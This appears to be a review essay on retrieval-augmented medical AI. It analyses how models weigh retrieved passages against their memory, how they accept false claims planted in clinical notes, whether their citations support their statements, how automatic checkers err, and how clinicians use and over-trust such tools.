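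Exam scores may also not reflect how a model handles the text it retrieves. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Meditron3-8B, a version of it with further training on medical text. The two scored less than 3 points apart on MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA. But when they answered health questions with a document that supported the wrong answer, Llama got 37.8% right and Meditron got 60.8%.

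Longer answers are closer to clinical reports but harder to grade. The MRAG study had GPT-4 judge pairs of long answers to consumers' health questions, with medical experts checking some of the judgements, and converted the results into chess-style ratings. With retrieval, GPT-4o's usefulness rating rose from 932 to 1,271, while its readability rating fell from 1,180 to 1,082. The ratings for medical knowledge also fell, but the paper's text lists knowledge among the improvements, so that result is unclear. These were general health questions, and none of the answers was a report on an individual patient.

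### When the source and the model's memory disagree

The comparisons above reflect both how often the retrieved text is right and what the model writes when that text conflicts with its memory. To separate these effects, suppose the system has to state one fact, such as a dose. Let m be the chance that the model's memory is right, s the chance that the retrieved passage is right and relevant, and f the chance that the model follows the passage when the two conflict. If errors in memory and errors in the source are independent, there are four cases.

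| Memory | Passage | How often this happens | Chance that the final text is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | ms | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | m(1 − s) | 1 − f |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − m)s | f |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − m)(1 − s) | 0 |

Adding them up gives:

accuracy = ms + m(1 − s)(1 − f) + (1 − m)sf

Multiplying out the brackets reduces this to:

accuracy = m + f(s − m)

A model that always answers from memory has accuracy m, and one that always follows the source passage has accuracy s. Always following the source therefore helps only if s is greater than m.

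In an invented example, m is 0.90 and s is 0.80 for a familiar drug, and m is 0.40 and s is 0.85 for a newly approved one.

| What the model does in a conflict | Familiar drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps to memory (f = 0) | 90% | 40% |
| Follows the passage half the time (f = 0.5) | 85% | 62.5% |
| Always follows the passage (f = 1) | 80% | 85% |
| Always picks the right one, if either is right | 98% | 91% |

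The same search system lowers accuracy by up to 10 points on the familiar drug and raises it by up to 45 on the new one. This may partly explain why retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's exam scores, where m was high and s was low because the search often returned nothing relevant. For a new drug or a revised guideline, m is low and s is high, provided that the corpus contains the new text.

Independence is not realistic, because models learn from Wikipedia, PubMed abstracts and copies of drug labels, so a model's memory and its source may contain the same mistake. The rule that s must exceed m still holds, because with a fixed f, accuracy is a weighted average of m and s. But the bottom row of the table depends on independence. If the retrieved passage were wrong whenever the model's memory was wrong about the familiar drug, no way of choosing between them could do better than 90%.

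The calculation also assumes that an irrelevant passage states a wrong dose, but the passage may state no dose at all. The model might then fall back on its memory, and the harm would be smaller. The calculation also counts every error equally, so a dose that is 10% too high counts as much as one that is ten times too high. Finally, it assumes that f is the same whether the passage is right or wrong, which experiments can test.

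### Altered drug doses

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed facts in source documents and recorded which answer each model gave. The 1,294 questions covered six subjects, including sports records, news and drug doses. GPT-4o wrote the 249 dose questions, with answers in milligrams, from drug pages in UpToDate, a subscription reference for clinicians. The researchers then multiplied the correct dose in the text by each of ten factors, from 0.1 to 10. Six models answered each question from memory and again with a version of the page.

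The middle columns below cover all six subjects, but only cases where either the model's memory or the document was right, not both. The last column covers only drug doses.

| Model | Followed a wrong document | Followed a right document | Dose accuracy: memory → correct page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 44.6% → 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 57.8% → 86.3% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 31.7% → 59.8% |
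| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% | 21.3% → 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 53.4% → 77.5% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 56.6% → 82.7% |

Every model followed right documents more often than wrong ones, so f differs between the two. But GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong document's answer about three times in five. Wu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o was the top-ranked general model at the time, yet it followed wrong documents more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet.

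If these rates replace f in the calculation, GPT-4o's accuracy on the familiar drug would be about 85% with the search, compared with 90% from memory, and Claude Opus's would stay at about 90%. On the new drug, both models' accuracy would rise from 40% to more than 80%. A model's ability to reject a wrong passage therefore matters mostly for drugs it already knows.

Drug doses were also hard to copy correctly. Even when given the correct page, GPT-4o got 14% of the dose questions wrong, more than in any other subject. A drug page contains many doses for different conditions, ages and formulations, and the model has to pick one, as with the clarithromycin label. Some of the errors could also come from the questions, since GPT-4o wrote and screened them.

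Across the test, models followed a document less often the further its value was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The original page gave the correct answer, 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It still answered 20 mg when the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the page gave 45 mg.

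When a system uses real sources, its errors are often plausible. The clarithromycin doses it could confuse differ only by a factor of two, so a model might not flag a dose retrieved from the wrong line.

The models also followed the document less often when they had given a high probability to their own answer. Wu and colleagues therefore built a system that generates one answer from memory and one with the document, then keeps the one the model rated more probable. Models give almost any answer a high probability when they have a document. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for this, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, it more often kept a wrong answer from memory when the document was right, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%. That is the more dangerous mistake for a newly approved drug, where memory is usually wrong. The method also works only with models whose probabilities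 are available.

Developers can change f through the prompt. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 in one prompt to rely strictly on the document and in another to use its own judgement. GPT-4 followed the document less often with the second prompt, especially when it was confident in its own answer. Medical systems often use a strict instruction to keep the text close to its citations. By the calculation above, this would improve accuracy for new drugs but reduce it for familiar ones whenever the search is less reliable than the model.

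When the system added four similar documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the wrong value in 38.3% of conflicts instead of 58.2%. But when the page was correct, extra documents lowered accuracy on dose questions from 86.3% to 81.9% for GPT-4o and from 82.7% to 71.9% for Claude Opus.

Wu and colleagues say that ClashEval contains far more errors than a real corpus would. Its rates therefore measure how models respond to a conflict, not how often conflicts occur. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

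### Two documents that contradict each other

Zhang and colleagues studied real, unaltered documents that disagree. HealthContradict has 920 items, each with a yes-or-no health question, a correct answer based on scientific evidence, one document supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong one. One question is whether coffee can help with weight loss. The documents average 2,347 words, so the model often has to work out each document's position from a long text.

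The last column below, calculated from the other three, gives the share of documents that would have to be correct for the model to answer more accurately with one document than from memory.

| Model | Memory | Correct document | Incorrect document | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 71% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 71% |
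| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | Never |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | Never |

If f were the same for right and wrong documents, the break-even share would equal the model's accuracy from memory. GPT-4o could break even with a much less reliable source because it resisted wrong documents far more often than right ones. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B needed a more reliable one. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than from memory even with the correct document, so no improvement in the corpus could have helped them on this test. A hospital that runs a small model locally to protect patients' privacy could have the same problem, so it makes sense to test the model with correct documents before paying for a better search.

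The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of the items, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4o did from memory. The instructions also told the models to answer from the document, so a model that followed a wrong document was partly doing what the researchers had asked. Retrieval systems often give similar instructions, so the results are still relevant to them.

When the models received both the correct and the incorrect document, the order affected their accuracy. GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct document first and 81.1% with the incorrect one first. Xiong and colleagues had found a related effect in 2024, when GPT-3.5 did worst if the useful passage was in the middle of the list and better if it was near the start or end. A retriever can easily rank a wrong passage above a right one, so the order of retrieved documents alone could change GPT-4o's accuracy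 by 13 points.

### False claims in convincing text

How often a model accepts a false claim also depends on how the text is written. A study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* (February 2026) tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the false claims came in social media conversations, in 300 invented cases that physicians had checked, and in real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

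Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations. Eyal Klang of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, who co-led the study, said current systems can "treat confident medical language as true by default". *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* found that larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions. Some of the 20 models had special medical training, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

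This wasn't a test of retrieval, because a discharge note is part of the patient's record. But an outdated label, a retracted trial and a sound guideline all use the same professional language, so a model that judges by style has little chance of telling them apart. Moving from Wikipedia to StatPearls or DailyMed should raise s, the share of passages that are right. But if more formal text also raises f, the remaining wrong passages will get into the report more often.

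The added sentence was also only one line in an otherwise genuine note. A wrong dose in a retrieved passage would likewise be surrounded by correct statements, and checking that the page comes from a respected source wouldn't reveal it.

In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, another of the study's leaders, calls for safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. The calculation above suggests one simple check. The system can have the model write the dose from memory before the search, compare it with the dose it writes afterwards, and flag any difference for the prescriber. With the invented values, memory and passage would conflict for 26% of doses of the familiar drug and 57% of doses of the new one, so the prescriber would have to look up most of the new drug's doses anyway. The check would also miss any error shared by the model's memory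 and its source, such as an old threshold that appears both in the training text and in an outdated guideline in the corpus.

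## Whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it

A prescriber who doubts a dose will often look at the reference beside it. If the reference looks right but doesn't contain the dose, it can settle a doubt that was justified. Four questions decide whether a citation does its job:

- Does the source exist?
- Is it about the same subject as the sentence?
- Does it contain the claim?
- Does every claim that needs a source have one?

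A cited source can exist but be unrelated to the sentence that cites it. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5 answer that made a claim about emollients (moisturising creams) and cited the PubMed record number of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

A source can also cover the right subject but not contain the claim. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less current.

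A reader has to check a report's text to tell whether every claim has a source, because the report could cite flawless sources for its definitions and none for its doses.

A sentence can pass all four checks and still be wrong, for example by accurately citing an outdated guideline. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, therefore adds a check of whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation, given its date, study design and the patients it covers.

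Researchers rarely test directly whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 41 measured whether the text was faithful to the evidence, and only 22 checked the evidence at a fine-grained level.

### Scoring one prescribing sentence

Suppose one sentence in a report on the invented 74-year-old makes four claims: "For pneumonia, give clarithromycin 250 mg every 12 hours for 7 to 14 days, and halve the dose in severe kidney disease." The sentence cites the dosing table from a drug label, a Wikipedia article that lists pneumonia among the drug's uses, and the abstract of a trial of a different antibiotic.

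| Claim | Label's dosing table | Wikipedia article | Trial abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug: clarithromycin treats pneumonia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dose: 250 mg every 12 hours | Yes | No | No |
| Duration: 7 to 14 days | Yes | No | No |
| Caution: halve the dose in severe kidney disease | No | No | No |

The caution is correct, but it comes from a different subsection of the label, which the system didn't retrieve.

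Two measures that *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines for medical answers summarise a table like this. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements whose citations together fully support them.

Precision here is 2 out of 3, or 67%, because the trial abstract supports none of the claims. Recall depends on what counts as a statement. If the whole sentence is one statement, recall is 0%, because no source supports the caution. If each claim is a statement, recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Some researchers count every pairing of a claim with a source, and here the source supports the claim in only 4 of the 12 pairings (33%). Figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both counted the same unit.

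Neither measure accounts for how a claim will be used. Recall is 75% even though the unsupported claim determines this patient's dose.

### How references get into the text

When a model writes references from memory, its typical error is to cite an article that doesn't exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, who also counted invented references in published papers, gave 26 models 69 biomedical passages each and asked for the missing reference (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). Overall, 55.4% of responses were invented and 14.9% were correct in every detail. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% invented and 31.8% correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, so about a fifth of the references it supplied were invented. GPT-5.5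 was correct in every detail in 48.1% of responses.

A reference with correct details may still not support the sentence that cites it. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 49.34% of citations were fully correct when compared with PubMed, and calls this an upper bound on reliability because the study did not check whether the articles supported the recommendations.

Jin and colleagues showed how easily a model can cite real articles that don't support its claims. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven instructions for formatting citations. When the models had to cite PubMed record numbers, every number matched an article. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so almost any number in the right range will match one. But the articles failed to support the claim in 96.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 85.7% for GPT-5. With conventional reference styles,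 many citations matched no article, and roughly half of the rest failed to support the claim.

Retrieval largely prevents invented references, because the model can copy references from the passages it receives. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that 125 of ChatGPT's 177 citations were invented, compared with 10 of Perplexity's 334 and none of OpenEvidence's. Long lists are riskier than short ones. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten, but ChatGPT-5 invented ten when the researchers asked for longer lists, all after the eleventh entry.

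The audit by Lotan and colleagues fits this pattern. It confirmed none of OpenEvidence's 4,979 references as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but it didn't test whether the sources support OpenEvidence's claims. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues rated OpenEvidence's answers as the easiest to verify, but they barely agreed with one another on that score (a weighted kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and most of them saw no citations.

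After retrieval, models typically err by citing a real passage for something it doesn't contain, as Kim and colleagues' models did with the ibuprofen study. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) tested four models on 500 biomedical questions, giving them three or five PubMed abstracts at a time. An automatic checker found that the cited abstract supported the sentence in only 27% to 41% of citations, and the rate fell when the models received more abstracts. Supplying the ideal documents improved the answers but did not greatly improve the citations, so much of the fault lay in how the models assigned references rather than in the search.

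A separate program can also attach references after the model has finished writing. Wang and colleagues had models answer from memory, then searched PubMed with each statement and attached the three closest abstracts. Citation recall was 79.7% and precision was 81.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 60.9% and 53.9% for Llama-3-8B. The matching step was the same for both, so GPT-4o presumably wrote more statements that an abstract could support.

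The typical error here is citing an abstract that covers the same drug and disease but doesn't contain the claim. The search is also a safety risk because it looks for text resembling whatever the model wrote. It can find a plausible source for a false statement as easily as for a true one, and the source isn't used to correct the text. Wang and colleagues' own method searches once before writing and again for each finished statement, and it beat the existing methods on both measures.

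The strictest approach allows the model to cite only exact quotations. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) goes furthest, with a system that picks out relevant sentences from a patient's notes and inserts them word for word into a template written by a model. This rules out invented content, but a sentence can still mislead out of context. If the model writes its own sentence and puts a quotation beside it, the typical error is a genuine quotation that supports only part of the sentence.

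### SourceCheckup

The best-known measurement of citation support in medicine comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their program, SourceCheckup, works in five steps:

1. It generates medical questions from reference material. In the 2024 version this was Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
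2. It puts each question to the model under test and collects the answer with its sources.
3. It splits the answer into individual statements.
4. A language model compares the statements with the sources and decides whether each source supports each statement. The 2024 version used GPT-4, which agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.
5. It calculates three scores: the share of links that open a valid page, the share of statements that at least one source supports, and the share of answers in which every statement has support.

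The 2025 study tested seven models on 800 questions, producing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support, and some sources contradicted the statements that cited them. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements had no support and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

The figure for answers is much worse than the figure for statements because one unsupported sentence fails the whole answer, even if the sentence is harmless and true. It doesn't mean that 50% to 90% of the answers were wrong. The two GPT-4o figures also suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half of the answers were fully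 supported.

Support also varied with the kind of question. In the 2024 version, the sources fully supported only 30% of the answers that GPT-4 with search gave to the Reddit questions. Results were better for questions from Mayo Clinic and UpToDate. Patients' questions are less likely to have a page that answers them directly.

The scoring passes a statement if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model cited that source for a different sentence. A clinician who opens only the reference beside a dose may therefore find less support than the score implies.

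### Measurements from 2026

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o came out in 2024. Newer measurements don't show that citation support has improved as much, although they cover different products and count differently.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews that Google's Gemini model wrote in response. The Overviews contained 24,060 statements, of which about half (12,175) had a citation the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements that cited a page their program couldn't read.

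The automatic checker HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. Agnoli and colleagues estimated the true figure at 56.7% after accounting for the checker's errors. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement only against the source attached to it, which is stricter than SourceCheckup's rule, so the two sets of results can't be ranked. They also mention a study of non-medical Overviews that found only 11% of claims lacked support, but its questions were simpler and it used a different checker.

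Among questions the researchers classed as high risk, such as possible emergencies, 17.6% of Overviews cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. Much of this gap came from long questions. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the shares were 7.5% and 4.3%.

The study also compared citation support with medical quality, judged by criteria that physicians had written for each question. The two were unrelated (correlation 0.01), and Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, so a reader couldn't use the citations to tell better Overviews from worse ones. One possible explanation is that Gemini answers mostly from memory and the system then looks for pages that match. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't have access to Gemini's answers with search turned off.

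Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether exact quotations work better. They gave 14 models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to put a word-for-word quotation after each clinical claim. A program checked that the quotation was in the sections. Then a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim. It saw only the question, the claim and the quotation, as a hurried clinician might.

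| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support after a search of the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

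Most models could copy text accurately but quoted too little to support everything in their sentences. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Of the 401 shortfalls Zhang and colleagues found in its quotations, 347 were details like this that were missing from the quotation. In another 40, the model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, for example by turning "should" into "must".

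DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the sections the models had received and found support for most of the additions (last column). The claims were therefore mostly grounded, but a clinician who saw only the quotation couldn't have known that. Longer sentences were fully supported less often, although both of the larger Claude models scored below GPT-5.4 at every sentence length. Instructing the models to quote evidence for every point in a sentence helped most of them but didn't close the gap.

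These conditions were favourable because the guidelines contained the answer to each question and the search usually found it. The test didn't include OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

### Programs that check support

Checking tens of thousands of statements by hand is too expensive, so all these studies used automatic checkers. A checker decides whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Large general models can do this with a suitable prompt. Smaller models can do it more cheaply after special training, so a hospital could run one on every report.

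Med-V1 is a small model, with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that checks whether a source supports a claim. Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at the US National Library of Medicine, built its training data almost entirely by machine. They sampled a million PubMed articles and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims from each, one the article supported and one it refuted. MedCPT then found the ten most relevant articles for each claim. Three language models rated how far each article supported the claim, on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement, and explained their ratings. A voting rule combined the ratings, and 1.5 million examples went into the training set.

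To check the machine-made ratings, three people with biomedical training labelled 100 examples separately and then agreed on a final answer for each. The machine-made rating matched the final answer in 74 cases. The annotators' first ratings matched it in 54, 57 and 69 cases, so careful people often differ on this task.

Jin and colleagues tested Med-V1 on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five existing datasets. Its two versions were right 72.8% and 73.2% of the time, up from about 51% for the same models before training. Large models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%.

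Part of Med-V1's 27% error rate comes from flaws in the test. Two reviewers examined 200 of its supposed errors and judged that about 70% were defensible answers or resulted from badly written claims. If that share held for the whole test, the true error rate would be closer to 8% or 9%. That estimate is probably too low, because the reviewers didn't look for wrong answers that faulty labels had marked as correct.

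Med-V1 was also trained only on titles and abstracts, so it can't confirm a dose adjustment that appears only in the full text. It doesn't assess the quality of the cited study.

Jin and colleagues then ran Med-V1 on 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, each with a single reference. It marked about 5% as contradicting their source. Reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. The other 68 included badly extracted claims, errors by Med-V1, and claims that needed the full text to check. In one confirmed case, a guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. Human authors also misattribute claims, so a system that copies a guideline's sentence along with its reference can repeat the mistake.

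### How a checker's errors change the results

Two rates describe a checker's errors. Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that it passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects. If p is the true share of supported statements, the checker will report:

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction that Agnoli and colleagues used:

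p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

On 100 statements that people had also judged, HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 they considered supported (76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 they considered unsupported (90.9%). Correcting for these error rates raises the estimated supported share from 47.1% to (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%.

The correction widens the interval. The uncorrected figure of 47.1% looks precise, with a 95% interval from 46.1% to 48.2%, because it comes from 12,175 statements. The interval for the corrected figure runs from 45.3% to 68.6% because the checker's error rates come from only 100 statements. Agnoli and colleagues would gain far more precision from having people label a few hundred more statements than from running the checker on thousands more.

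With the HallOumi checker's error rates, a system with perfect citations would score only about 76%, and one whose citations were all worthless would still score about 9%. Readers need to compare a result with that maximum of about 76% before calling it good or bad.

Other checkers are too lenient. At TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, research teams submitted systems that answered patients' questions with PubMed references. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues) gives scores for some of the systems from both human experts and a checker based on Llama-3.3. The table gives the share of citations that supported their sentences.

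| System's language model | Experts | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (one team) | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama 8B (another team) | 92.4% | 98.0% |

The experts' scores for the two small Llama systems differed by 63 points, while the checker's differed by 21. A developer relying on the checker could judge a system adequate when experts would reject seven in ten of its citations. Gupta and colleagues consider the two kinds of scores broadly consistent but have not yet analysed the relationship in detail.

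Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and two physicians agreed 91.3% of the time on whether sources supported 300 cited claims. Most disagreements involved a small medical inference. For example, a source advises against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the cited claim is that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The physicians' reading is more natural, but it can go too far, since a drug to avoid at an eGFR below 30 may still need a lower dose at 45.

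A checker may also favour text from its own model family. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did. Zhang and colleagues tested for the same bias in judgements of support by repeating the judgements with models from two other companies, and found no sign of it. Comparing one sentence with one quotation probably depends less on taste than choosing the better of two answers.

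Error rates matter even more when a hospital uses a checker to flag individual sentences. Suppose HallOumi checked 100 cited sentences from a system as weak as Google's Overviews, with 57 supported and 43 not. It would flag about 53 of them, and about 39 of those flags would be correct. If it checked 100 sentences from a much better system, with 95 supported and 5 not, it would flag about 27, and only 4 or 5 of those flags would be correct. A prescriber would have to dismiss about five false alarms for every correct flag.

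## How clinicians check a report through its citations

Automatic checkers make too many mistakes to replace a reader, so a person still makes the last check on a cited sentence. That person has to open the source, find the relevant passage, compare it with the sentence, and judge whether the advice applies to the patient.

That last judgement matters for the invented 74-year-old. The label's dosing table supports the standard clarithromycin dose, but she should get half that dose because of her kidney disease. To notice this, the clinician needs to check her kidney function in the record and read a different subsection of the label.

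### The time a full check takes

Studies of how doctors look things up give a rough idea of the time involved. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) summarises two of them. Around 2000, Ely and colleagues observed 103 family physicians, who raised 1,101 questions while seeing patients. They looked for answers to only 399 (36%) and spent an average of less than 2 minutes on each. In a 2022 study of 31 generalists, online resources could answer 93% of questions, but 32% of questions took more than 5 minutes.

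Suppose a report has 20 sourced statements, each with its own link, and a clinician needs 2 minutes to open a link, find the relevant passage and compare it with the statement. Checking all 20 takes 40 minutes, not counting the time needed to judge whether the advice suits the patient. The true figure could be lower, because a link saves the search for a source, or higher, if some statements take longer to check. If 6 statements took 5 minutes each and the other 14 took 1 minute each, the total would be 44 minutes.

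An AI draft saves much less time than a full check takes. *SWOT Analysis of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a general overview, reports that automated documentation can cut note-writing time by more than 20%. A 20% cut saves 4 minutes on a report that takes 20 minutes to write by hand, which is enough to check two statements. At that rate, a report would have to take 200 minutes to write by hand for the saving to cover a full check.

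This comparison is somewhat unfair to systems that search for sources, because the 20% comes from tools that turn a conversation into a note. A clinician who writes a treatment plan by hand also has to look things up, and a system that finds the sources saves some of that work. But it would have to save ten times as much to make up for the time spent checking everything. Clinicians who want to finish sooner than they would without the draft can check only a few statements, and the obvious ones to choose are those about doses, interactions and contraindications.

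### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use an AI service of this kind. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Physicians within ten years of graduation used it most relative to their numbers, followed by residents and fellows.

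Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* found that 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions. Other uses included finding studies, writing insurance appeals and preparing teaching material. Physicians asked about treatment in 33.1% of their questions and about diagnosis in 13.9%. In *OpenEvidence*, the Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) points out that most published tests cover diagnosis and exam questions, so how reliably these tools choose a treatment or a dose is largely unknown.

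Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. According to Nonalgorithmic, the share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty and was highest in emergency medicine. Among surgeons, 70% of questions were on nonsurgical topics. These figures probably overstate how often clinicians asked about unfamiliar subjects, because a language model sorted the questions by topic. It might count an emergency doctor's question about a heart attack as cardiology, although emergency doctors treat heart attacks routinely. Still, many clinicians asked about subjects in which they would struggle to recognise a wrong answer without reading the source.

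Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. *JAMA*'s publisher has a multi-year agreement that gives OpenEvidence the full text of 13 medical journals, according to EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence strikes content partnership deal with JAMA*. The data come from OpenEvidence's platform, so outsiders could not easily have done the study without the company.

In the accompanying editorial, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross noted that the study didn't assess whether the answers were right, whether clinicians found them accurate, or how they affected care. The study also couldn't separate questions asked during a visit from those asked while preparing for one. Most users came back each month, but the three warned that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit". They also warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the system has interpreted the source correctly or applied it properly to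 the patient. They left open whether ready-made summaries strengthen young doctors' learning or replace the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

### Following wrong advice

A clinician who doesn't check the citations may still recognise bad advice and reject it. Experiments on automation bias measure how often clinicians fail to do this. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

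Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a language-model assistant that retrieves clinical guidelines. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with hard-to-diagnose conditions. Computer randomization determined whether the doctor had the assistant, which listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment.

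The researchers then looked at the consultations in which the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong. When the doctors could see that suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. In the consultations without assistance, the software still produced suggestions but the doctors didn't see them, and their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time, because difficult cases mislead doctors and software alike. The assistant's likely effect was the 17-point difference, but a study without the hidden suggestions might have attributed the whole 55.8% to the assistant.

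That difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the data are compatible with anything from no harm to a large harm. Unlike doctors in practice, the doctors without the assistant also had no reference materials, which probably made the assistant look more useful. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Earlier experiments with other kinds of software found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review calls it plausible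 that fluent text from language models worsens this bias toward accepting suggestions, but found no study that tested this directly.

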